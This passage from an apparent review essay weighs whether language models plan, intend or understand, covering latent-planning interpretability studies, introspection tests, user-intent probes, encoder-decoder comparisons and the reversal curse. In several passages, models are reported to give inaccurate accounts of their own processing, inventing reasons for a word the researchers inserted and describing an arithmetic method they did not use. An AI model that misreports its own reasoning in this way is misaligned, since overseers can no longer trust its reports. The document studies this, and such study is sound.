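Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that writing one token at a time also makes models unreliable. His argument assumes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the answer cannot return. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.01, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. LeCun accepted that training can reduce e but thought the problem would remain until developers gave up autoregressive models. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still held this view in September 2025, when he told a seminar at New York University that such models "are doomed".

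This argument is about accuracy, but it gives each token a separate chance of being wrong, roughly as if the writer had nothing in mind. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them.

The first assumption is clearly false, since some words are much harder to get right than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. They propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest:

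P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens. If 45 of an answer's 500 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others have an error rate of 0.01%, the answer is correct about 61% of the time. That is much better than 0.7%, but the figure falls back to 0.7% for a 5,000-token answer if key tokens still make up 9% of it. Accuracy escapes exponential decay only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, but they haven't measured this.

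They also point out that sampling several answers and taking the most common one raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. They think uniform, independent errors couldn't explain this. But such errors could explain it if the wrong answers were scattered and the right ones agreed.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three. A model can write a wrong intermediate result and later correct it. Miranda suggests replacing LeCun's formula with a process in which the model can go off track and recover. Suppose a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each token, and a model that is off track has a 5% chance of recovering. After the first hundred tokens or so, it will be on track about 83% of the time, however long the answer gets. Whether real models behave like this is an empirical question, and Miranda expects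 the answer to depend partly on whether a program checks the model's steps as it goes.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still analyses long outputs under the pessimistic assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable if success means matching a fixed text, since a wrong word stays wrong whatever follows it. But it fits poorly when a model makes a slip in a calculation, corrects it and ends with the right number.

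Training also affects how well a model recovers from mistakes. In pretraining, a model never has to continue from its own mistakes, but in reinforcement learning it does. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, credit this with fixing the problem. LeCun's argument is therefore more worrying for a base model than for a current chatbot.

Predicting the next token well can also require looking ahead. Suppose a text reads "Someone who handles financial records is", and the next words will be "an accountant" with probability 0.7, "an auditor" with probability 0.1 and "a bookkeeper" with probability 0.2. The right probability for "an" is then 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and a model can only get it by taking the possible nouns into account. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds generally, by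 proving a one-to-one correspondence between autoregressive models and energy-based models, which score whole sequences.

That proof is about which functions are possible, so it doesn't show that any trained network looks ahead. Some small trained networks do look ahead. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that autoregressive models perfectly solved puzzles that require lookahead when they had enough data and a suitable training objective, though diffusion models needed far fewer examples.

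### When a representation counts as a plan

Researchers call it latent planning when a model's internal representation of something it will write later shapes the words it writes first. "Latent" distinguishes this from a plan the model writes out. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a test. They use a second network to break the model's activations into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment and many of them tied to a recognisable word or concept. A feature counts as part of a plan for a later word if it meets two conditions:

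1. The feature represents the later word, in the sense that it pushes the model's output towards that word more than towards nearly any other.
2. Suppressing the feature early on changes the very next token and at least one token between there and the later word, and the later word no longer appears.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature represents the word but makes a difference only just before the model writes it. They leave a case undecided if suppressing the feature produces gibberish, or if the word was already in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to it there.

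Many earlier studies only trained a probe to predict a future word from the model's current activations, and counted success as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this isn't enough, because a probe could predict many of the later numbers when a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the task doesn't require any planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

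Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write something that leads up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would still write "is", so this example shows only forward planning.

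### Rabbits and habits

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not write most of the line and then look for a rhyme.

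When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended with "a powerful habit", and the words before the rhyme also changed. In 25 poems, they also inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, often restructuring the sentence to fit it. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light" and originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

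This meets both conditions, and it refutes the claim that a system writing one token at a time can't have anything in mind beyond the next token. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, so Claude may not always plan its rhymes. For the other poems, they couldn't tell whether Claude had no plan or their tools had missed it. The carrot poem suggests that a plan can leave some choices open, since two possible endings were active at once.

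Nainani and colleagues tried the carrot line on a much smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features passed their test. Some responded to the sounds in "grab it" and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to", and these combined to produce "habit" only at the last word. The two models' rhymes were equally good, so a reader couldn't have told from the poems which model had planned.

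The evidence from larger models is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and had Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters complete the couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. They traced how it did this and found that the ending usually had little influence on most of the line. Near the end, the model used the first line to determine the rhyme sound.

They then changed the features for that sound, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To check for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original and altered lines and compared how well each led up to the new rhyme. The altered line did so no better than the original, so the intervention had changed the wording without preparing for the new ending. A small minority of the couplets did show planning over a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night"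 was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more than ten models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and within each family they did so best on the largest model. If being able to decode the rhyme in advance counts as planning, the large models all seemed to plan.

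To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran pairs of prompts whose lines ended in different rhyme words, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at the line break from one prompt into the other and checked which rhyme the model produced. This switched the rhyme in 63% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, but had close to zero effect in every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B. Those models instead used the rhyme word itself when they had to produce a rhyme. Copying the activations from that word switched the rhyme in about three quarters of completions for the largest Qwen and Llama models.

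This clearly shows why decoding can mislead. A line break may carry information about the rhyme simply because the network attends to the previous word there, even if nothing later uses that information. The result for Gemma-3-27B is imprecise, since it comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. It also measures only the final rhyme. It shows that the model carries the required sound forward, but not that it chose a word at the line break or wrote the rest of the line to suit that word, as planning in the full sense would require.

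Size alone can't explain these results, because a 27-billion-parameter model passed where a 70-billion-parameter model failed. The evidence for newer models comes mostly from decoding their activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method for translating activations into ordinary sentences. The translations for Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". That is quite believable given what Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but a translation of the model's activations isn't by itself evidence that those activations shaped the line.

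### Planning a few tokens ahead

Planning over shorter distances seems to be more common. Hanna and Ameisen used the sentence about financial records and similar ones to test whether a model picks "a" or "an" to suit the noun it is about to write. The smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when it should. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and removing them made it less likely to write "an".

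The smaller models made mistakes even when they could work out the answer. In a similar task about how many dogs were left, they still wrote "there are 1 dog". They had the answer before writing the verb but didn't make the verb agree with it. Some middle-sized models also had weak features for the coming noun, and making these features five times as strong led the models to choose "an" much more often.

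Nainani and colleagues found similar short plans in Gemma-2-2B when it wrote computer code. They selected 60 simple programming problems that the model could solve. In one, it had to sort pairs of items by the second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was already active just before the model wrote a comma, eight tokens ahead of the "1" itself. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In another problem, suppressing a feature for a "2" in a formula made the model switch to a different method that gave wrong answers.

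The same model improvised on other problems, and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. The version without instruction training did as well on problems that needed only improvisation but worse on those that involved planning. It still planned, though less effectively, so pretraining on next-token prediction produced some planning and later training improved it.

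Hanna and Ameisen suggest why pretraining doesn't produce more planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", the training program still gives it the correct "an" before it predicts the noun. The model incurs a small loss on one token and never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from the tokens it has chosen, so this training may put more pressure on it to plan. Nobody has yet shown this by comparing the same model's plans before and after reinforcement learning.

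### Whole paragraphs

When a model plans a rhyme or a grammatical article, it settles one word. But to mean something by an answer, a speaker more plausibly needs some idea of the answer's content. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in Llama-3.2-3B. They took the model's activations at a paragraph break and tried to reconstruct the paragraph it was about to write.

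One method put the activations into a copy of the model that had seen nothing else and let it continue. The other trained a simple map from the activations to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, then turned the summary back into text. Each result was scored by its similarity to the real paragraph. Random text scored 0.20, the two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55, and letting the model write the paragraph again with the full text in view scored 0.82. The activations were about as useful for predicting the paragraph as its first five tokens.

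They mostly recovered the subject. The second method got at least the general area right 76% of the time, compared with 4% for random text, but it reproduced a moderate amount of detail only 3% of the time. The first method did so 15% of the time. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of a whole document from the activations just after the prompt, they again got the subject much more often than the details.

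To examine when the information appears, they also had Gemma-2-9B write about one topic and then another, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. Text reconstructed from just before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 for text reconstructed from the break itself. The model seems to have turned to the second topic only at the break.

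Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as decodability, so by the stricter standard these results are only suggestive. The first method shows that a copy of the model can use the activations to write something similar, but the original model might have relied on the prompt instead. The lack of detail isn't good evidence against meaning either, since people often begin a paragraph knowing its subject and discover the details as they write. The result matters more for a yes-or-no question, where the first word commits the writer to a position. The test there is whether the model has represented its answer before it writes "Yes" and whether changing that representation changes the answer, which a match in general subject matter wouldn't show.

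### Words put in a model's mouth

If a model sometimes settles on a word in advance, it might be able to tell that word from one that someone else supplied. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025) reports a test of this. Developers can write part of a chatbot's reply, and the chatbot then continues as though it had written that part. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word such as "bread" as the answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

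The models could have worked this out from the text alone, because "bread" was an odd response to the sentence. To find out whether they also used their earlier activations, Lindsey repeated the test with the same text but added a representation of "bread" to the activations while the model was reading the sentence. The model then denied intending the word much less often, and sometimes invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread.

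Adding the same representation after the word "bread", while the model read the question about whether it had meant to say that word, didn't have this effect. Lindsey used 50 combinations of sentences and words, and also tested adding a representation of an unrelated word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the models he tested.

These controls help answer an objection to a related experiment, in which Lindsey asked models whether they could detect a concept he had added. Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues that a "yes" in such tests can come from a general shift towards affirmative answers. That would not explain the "bread" result well, since adding "bread" too late should then have shifted the answers too. In the detection experiment, Lindsey also found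 no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report no false positives when they added nothing.

So when a model is asked whether it meant a word, its answer depends partly on what it represented before the word appeared. We expect the same, in part, of a person who says "rats" and then explains that she meant "cats". But the researchers had put "bread" into the model's earlier representations, and the model answered that it had meant the word and made up an explanation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier states influence the report, but not that the report is accurate. Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku gives another reason for caution. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum,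 it described the school method of carrying the one.

Having a concept active is also different from intending to say the word. A person may have bread on her mind because she is hungry and still say "bread" by mistake. Lindsey calls the relevant state a "prior intention", in scare quotes, which seems right because the test can't distinguish a settled choice from a thought that made the word seem natural.

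### What the user wants

Conversation also requires attention to the other person's intentions. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models represent what a user hopes to get from a message. In his examples, users share something they made, such as a birdhouse. Some are proud of it and want acknowledgment, while others want blunt criticism. The messages all end with the same words, so only the opening shows which response the user wants.

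Kwon used eight different wordings for each intention and tested his probes on wordings left out of their training. In all six models he tried, from four families, a probe identified the user's intention essentially every time. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. The probes also worked almost perfectly on two models that had only been pretrained, which supports Andreas's suggestion that predicting text leads a model to represent what the writer wants.

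In a harder version, the model had to infer whether the user wanted praise or scrutiny from context, such as whether a birdhouse was a birthday present for the user's mother or an item for a portfolio. The probes were right 87% to 95% of the time. Word counting reached 65% here, because people use different words for birthdays and portfolios, so this result is weaker evidence.

Three of the models often failed to act on what they represented. When the user only wanted acknowledgement, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B withheld feedback 57% to 65% of the time, compared with 82% to 93% for the other three. Kwon raised the first group's scores to between 85% and 98% by strengthening a direction in the activations closely related to the user's intention. Telling Qwen2.5-3B what the user wanted worked about as well, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered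 its score.

Strengthening that direction also made the Qwen models withhold most of the feedback from users who had asked for it, so it didn't simply help the models do what each user wanted. And choosing between two possible intentions, in messages written for the experiment, is a small part of understanding people. But Bender and Koller define understanding as working out the speaker's communicative intent from an expression, and models trained only on text do that on this narrow task. A bad reply doesn't show that a model failed to work out the intent.

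### How far this goes towards Grice

Grice's three clauses concern the effect a speaker intends to have on an audience and the audience's recognition of that intention. All three require something that comes before the words and guides them. The rhyme experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku had something of this kind, at least for some poems.

It falls short of the first clause because the clause requires a goal concerning a reader, and ending a line with "rabbit" is a goal concerning only the text. The features for "accountant" have the same limitation, since they explain why the model wrote "an" whether it was trying to inform someone or just completing a sentence. The experiments come much closer to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's weaker requirement, that a thought explain the words.

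Kwon's study also considers the audience. A model that leaves out criticism because it represents the user as wanting acknowledgement is adapting what it writes to a particular person. If it did this to make her feel that someone appreciated her work, it would satisfy the first clause. But it might only have learned that messages like hers go with replies without criticism. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to find a representation of the effect on the user, change it, and see whether the model chose different words to bring about the new effect.

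This evidence does not address the second or third clause. Kwon's probes show a model recognising a user's intention, but the second clause is about a model intending the user to recognise the model's intention. Lindsey's experiment is about a model's access to its own earlier states and does not involve the user's beliefs.

Researchers could test these clauses using Grice's contrast between telling someone something and leaving a handkerchief for a detective to find. In some conversations, a model would do best by telling a user a fact openly, and in others by letting her discover it without noticing any help. She would end up with the same belief either way, but only in the first case should the model intend her to recognise what it is doing. If a feature distinguished the two cases, and suppressing it made the model stop signalling that it was telling her something, that would be the first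 direct evidence about the second clause. The prompts would have to avoid mentioning openness or concealment, because otherwise the feature might only reflect the instructions.

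## Whether encoders understand text better than decoders

A common saying in the field is that encoders understand text and decoders generate it. *History, Development, and Principles of Large Language Models* (2024) assigns encoders to "understanding tasks" and warns that decoder-only models can struggle to understand context deeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that BERT can learn a new task from a few thousand examples because it "already understands language". If the saying is right, some objections to chatbots apply specifically to decoders, and BERT should be judged to understand text better than GPT does.

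The claim that encoders understand text better than decoders could be based on what an encoder sees, how developers train it, or what people use it for. Unlike a decoder, an encoder sees the text on both sides of each word and learns by restoring hidden words. People mostly use encoders to classify and search texts, not to hold conversations.

The weakest of these reasons is that encoders are used for "understanding tasks". The term mostly means tasks whose answer is a label or a passage from the text. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) lists sentiment analysis among the tasks that involve "understanding and extracting meaning from text", but deciding whether a film review is favourable doesn't obviously take more understanding than writing one.

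None of these reasons counts against Bender and Koller's argument, which applies to BERT as well as GPT because the words on both sides of a gap are form. Anyone who thinks that encoders understand text and decoders don't needs a different argument, presumably that encoders do more with the form they get.

### An encoder that predicts the next token

The features that people associate with encoders don't have to go together. In *ENTP*, Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained encoders to predict the next token. To continue "The bat", the encoder processes both words without a causal mask and makes its prediction at the last position. Once the text is "The bat flew", the encoder recomputes all its vectors, so its vector for "bat" can now draw on "flew". A decoder would keep the vector it computed for "bat" before "flew" was added.

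Keeping earlier vectors saves a lot of computation. A decoder that writes 1,000 tokens compares about 500,000 pairs of positions in each layer, while an encoder that recomputes every vector for each new token compares about 334 million. Chatbots therefore use a causal mask largely to save computation. Next-token prediction doesn't require a causal mask, as long as the input excludes the words that come later.

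When Ewer and colleagues trained small models of both kinds on web text, the encoder predicted tokens slightly better. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was 103.8, compared with 110.0 for the decoder. The encoder also got 38.0% of questions about pronouns wrong, while the decoder got 43.5% wrong and guessing would get 50% wrong. These are weak models, and the gaps may not carry over to large ones.

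The clearest difference came from an artificial task called Count3, in which a model continues a list of numbers. When the list has n numbers, the next one depends on how many pairs from the list add up to a multiple of n when combined with the latest number. For example, if the list has 16 numbers and the latest is 49, the pair 41 and 38 counts, because the three add up to 128, a multiple of 16. When the list grows to 17 numbers, the model has to look for multiples of 17 instead, so it cannot reuse its earlier calculations.

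Small encoders learned Count3 almost perfectly, and so did BERT after fine-tuning. Small decoders failed, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 struggled. Ewer and colleagues prove that, if a plausible conjecture about how much computation the task takes is true, a decoder would need more and more layers as the list got longer. But they show that a decoder could do the task if it first wrote out intermediate steps, as many current chatbots do.

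### Models trained on the same text

BERT and GPT models differ in size and training text, so comparing them doesn't show what the encoder design contributes. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of models, called Ettin, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoder and decoder in each pair differed only in their attention masks and training objectives. The team also converted each finished model to the other type by switching its mask and objective and training it on up to 50 billion more tokens.

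| Ettin model | Inference test | Retrieval | Generative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 400 million | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Decoder, 400 million | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Encoder, 1 billion | 91.8 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
| Decoder, 1 billion | 89.9 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Decoder converted to encoder, 1 billion | 89.0 | 43.2 | 52.5 |

In the inference test, MNLI, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The encoder with 400 million parameters beat the converted decoder with 1 billion. That comparison slightly favors the encoder, because the team could train the largest models on only a third as much text, but the encoder also won at equal size. In retrieval, where a model finds the passage that answers a query, converting the decoder nearly closed its gap with the encoder at the largest size.

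Decoders clearly won on the generative tasks, but "generative" is a misleading name for some of them. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the ending that makes sense for a description of an everyday scene. The 400-million-parameter decoder scored 54.3 on it and the encoder 46.8. If the encoder's success on MNLI counts as understanding, the decoder's success on HellaSwag probably should too. Still, the test was awkward for the encoders, which had to write by filling gaps at the end of a text, with almost nothing to the right of the gap.

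Two pronoun tests don't show that encoders are generally better at working out who a text is about, though such tests might seem to favour them because the words that settle who "she" is often come later. On WinoGender, the 400-million-parameter encoder was right 70.3% of the time and the decoder 55.3%, not far above chance. But on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the decoder was slightly ahead, with 71.8% to the encoder's 70.7%.

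In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) compared masked and next-token pretraining by training 38 models. They removed the causal mask from every model before fine-tuning, so the models differed only in their pretraining. Masked training generally gave better results, especially for classifying texts and finding answers in a passage. Next-token training did as well or better at labelling individual words, for example as names, and its models learned faster at first. Next-token training followed by masked training produced the best models, beating masked training alone for the same amount of computation.

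This seems to conflict with the Ettin results, in which converted decoders didn't catch up on MNLI. Weller and colleagues suggest that next-token training had an advantage in the smaller study because models learn from every token, whereas in masked training they learn only from the hidden ones, which matters more when there is less text. The length of the conversion relative to the original training may matter too. Both teams used about 50 billion tokens for the conversion, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues started from models trained on 100 billion tokens, and most of the Ettin models had been trained on around 2 trillion.

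A further experiment counts against the idea that encoders read well because they are trained to restore hidden words. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted encoders to medical text. They trained some of them to predict the next token, using a causal mask, for most of the process, then switched back to masked training for a short final phase. On average, these encoders outperformed those given only masked training by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points in French and 0.3 to 0.8 in English.

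The detour also helped the encoders retain information from long documents. A probe that used the encoder's summary vector to predict whether a document contained an inserted medical fact was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% without the detour. This may be because next-token training gives the network something to learn at every position. The benefit on the medical tasks disappeared when the researchers froze the lowest eight layers during the detour, so it seems to depend on changes to those layers.

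Together with the results of Ewer and colleagues, this suggests that encoders' advantage comes more from using the context on both sides of a word than from their training objective. The advantage is real but small, at least for models of up to a billion parameters.

### "A is B" and "B is A"

The reversal curse looks like a more serious problem for decoders. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that a language model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about "B is A". For example, a model that learns from its training text that Ruth Vane's husband is Ivor Pell may be unable to say who Ivor Pell's wife is. Anyone who understands what a husband is can make this inference, so the failure seems to count against the model's inferential competence.

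However, strong models can often reverse a fact if it is in the prompt, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. So a model may know how husbands and wives are related and still fail to retrieve the reversed fact from its weights. Similarly, someone who knows a song by heart may struggle to say which line comes before a given one.

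The failure is unsurprising given next-token training. Training on "Ruth's husband is Ivor" raises the probability of "Ivor" after "Ruth's husband is". It doesn't raise the probability of "Ruth" after "Ivor's wife is", which the model needs to answer the reverse question. Masked training sometimes hides "Ruth" instead, so the model has to predict her name from his.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested how much this helps. They trained models on invented facts, stating many of them in both directions so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible. They stated the remaining facts in only one direction and tested the models on the reverse. They tried decoders trained to predict the next token, encoders trained to fill in masked tokens, and decoders trained to predict a complete sentence after reading a copy with gaps in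 it. In the table, the "source" is the name that comes first in the original fact, such as "Ruth".

| Dataset | Next-token training | Encoder with masked training | Decoder with gapped copies | Source never a prediction target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

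In the version in the last column, training never hid the source, though it still hid other words. The encoder could see the whole sentence in both directions, but it was never trained to predict "Ruth" from "Ivor", and it got none of the reverse questions right. Seeing both sides of a word therefore isn't enough to remove the curse, because the model also has to be trained to predict the source.

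The middle columns don't show that encoders reverse facts better than decoders do. For the nonsense and celebrity datasets, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared BERT-Large with Gemma 3, which has more than ten times as many parameters and differs in many other ways besides the mask. They trained the models from scratch only on Simple Reversal, where the encoder and the decoder with gapped copies performed almost equally well.

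Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for evidence that a model that passes the test represents the marriage once and can use that representation in either direction. They compared the network's internal state when it was about to answer "Ivor" with its state when it was about to answer "Ruth". The two states were far apart, and in the encoder they differed about as much as the states for unrelated facts. A simple classifier also found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, though they allow that a more complicated mapping might connect them.

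If so, masked training has taught the encoder two associations where a person seems to need only one fact. The scores make this look more impressive than it is. But the encoder hasn't just memorised the reversed sentence, since it never saw it during training.

### Text that fills in from all sides

The same question applies to masked diffusion models, which generate text. Like BERT, they use bidirectional attention and learn by restoring masked tokens, but the share of masked tokens varies during training from almost none to almost all. They generate text by starting with a fully masked sequence and filling it in over several rounds, in any order. Researchers have found that these models are less prone to the reversal curse than autoregressive models.

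Jeon and colleagues point out that masked training alone doesn't explain this. Hiding "Ruth" in "Ruth's husband is Ivor" teaches a model to recover her name when the gap comes before "Ivor", but in "Ivor's wife is ___" the gap comes after it. The model still needs some way to transfer what it learned from one word order to the other.

Their explanation, which they work out for a network with one layer, separates what the network stores from how it retrieves it. The score for "Ruth" as the missing word includes this term:

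attention from the gap to "Ivor" × strength of the link from "Ivor" to "Ruth"

Training strengthens the link, which is the same whichever side of the gap "Ivor" is on, so only the attention changes. Suppose the link has a strength of 6, and the attention from the gap to "Ivor" is 0.8 in the original order and 0.5 in the reverse order. Multiplying strength by attention gives a term of 4.8 in the original order and 3.0 in the reverse order, so "Ruth" still gets a substantial boost when the order is reversed.

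The test used pairs of letters such as "d" and "D", with the lowercase letter always first in training. Depending on the length of the sequence, the diffusion models got 34% to 56% of the reversed cases right, while an autoregressive model got none. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the network represented position. In sequences of ten tokens, accuracy in the reverse order was only 11.5% when each token's vector included its position, which makes the link between the letters depend on position too. It rose to 99.8% when position affected only the attention scores, through a simple adjustment for distance.

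This is compatible with the finding that models store the two directions separately, because the studies compare different things. Jeon and colleagues show that one link, from "Ivor" to "Ruth", can work in both word orders. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare predicting "Ruth" from "Ivor" with predicting "Ivor" from "Ruth", which would use two different links even on Jeon's account. A model could well have both links and use each in either order. This would also explain why an encoder fails completely when "Ruth" is never a target, because training would then not form the link from "Ivor" to "Ruth".

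*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that larger diffusion models still have some reversal failures despite their two-sided attention. Researchers have attributed these failures to causes such as fragmented names and imbalances in the training data.

### Predicting concepts instead of words

A decoder can also overcome the reversal curse, at least partly, without seeing later words or training on reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on facts about 100 invented couples. They also trained it on statements that seem empty, such as "The wife of Ruth's husband is Ruth" and "The name of Ivor is Ivor". The model's accuracy on reverse questions rose from near zero to about 50%. This is consistent with Coda-Forno's result, because the added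 statements make "Ruth" a prediction target, though never in a sentence that mentions "Ivor".

The remedy is fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names. The simpler statement "The name of Ruth is Ruth" didn't work at all. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering that Ivor's wife is Ivor.

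The effect of name length suggests that names are partly responsible for the failure to reverse facts. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested this by giving each person and each relation its own vector, so that the network never had to recognise or spell a name. An ordinary decoder then learned to reverse facts it had seen in only one direction. It scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always comes first and 0.5 that it always comes second. Neither the causal mask nor left-to-right prediction prevented it from learning the rule.

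Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why names cause difficulty. A network represents a person in its lower layers when it reads their name and in its upper layers when it is about to write that name, and it may never connect the two representations. Similar names also activate many of the same units, so learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about another.

In 2022 LeCun proposed a different kind of model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which an encoder turns both the context and the missing part into vectors. The model learns to predict the vector of the missing part, not its exact tokens. He argued that exact details are often unpredictable and don't matter. For example, someone might finish "The shop shuts at" with "five", "5 pm" or "five o'clock". A model that predicts text has to divide its probability among these, whereas a JEPA could give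 them all nearly the same vector.

A JEPA could solve its task trivially by giving everything the same vector, so its training has to prevent this. Wang and Sun built a version in which the predicted vector had to be closer to the right answer than to the answers for other examples. It learned to reverse facts about named people without reversed training data, while keeping the causal mask. But its scores fell as the network got deeper and as more people shared a first or last name, and Wang and Sun had to specify where in the network to find each person's representation.

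The experiment gives some support to LeCun's view of what a model should predict. It doesn't support the saying about encoders and decoders, because this JEPA still worked from left to right. It also doesn't answer Bender and Koller's argument, since a vector computed from text contains nothing that wasn't in the text. Their argument wouldn't apply in the same way to a JEPA or a decoder that also learned from video.

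### Which kind of understanding favours encoders

Encoders have a measurable advantage on only one account of understanding, inferential competence, and their lead on MNLI is about three percentage points for models with 400 million parameters. The reversal curse adds little to the case for encoders, because a decoder that had to predict the same names did just as well in the one fair comparison. Nobody has trained an encoder anywhere near the size of a current chatbot, so the advantage might grow or vanish at that scale. Weller and colleagues expect that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would beat the converted decoders, with 7 billion or more, that led the retrieval rankings at the time.

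The causal mask is also less of a handicap in conversation than it might seem, because a chatbot processes the whole question before it begins its reply, and every word of the reply can draw on the whole question. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues mention that giving a decoder the same text twice is another way around the mask. If the text is "The bat flew", the vector for "bat" in the second copy can draw on "flew" in the first.

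If understanding is a reliable ability to reply sensibly, decoders understand text better than encoders, because encoders with ordinary masked training are poor at producing replies. A defender of encoders could compare them to Block's paralysed person, who understands every word but can't answer. The comparison would explain why an encoder's poor replies aren't evidence that it lacks understanding, but it wouldn't be evidence that the encoder understands more than a decoder.

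The evidence is mixed on whether encoders build better models of the situation a text describes. They did better than decoders on WinoGender but worse on HellaSwag, and Othello-GPT built a model of the board despite having a causal mask. The remaining accounts of understanding give no reason to prefer either design. Matching words to things requires some connection to the things, which seeing the words on both sides doesn't provide, and nobody has explained why removing a causal mask would give a network conscious experience.

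## Whether a separate encoder gives a model a message to express

Even if encoders understand text no better than decoders, an encoder-decoder model might come closer to intending something by what it writes. The two-part design was standard in machine translation before chatbots, and a translation system starts with content that its output has to match. If the source says a ferry isn't running and the translation says it is, the translation is wrong, however fluent. Data-to-text systems, which turn figures into sentences, are similar. If a table gives Leeds a 10% chance of rain and the system writes "Expect rain in Leeds", it has misreported the table even if rain falls. A chatbot often has no such content to match, as when it writes a poem about a hedgehog.

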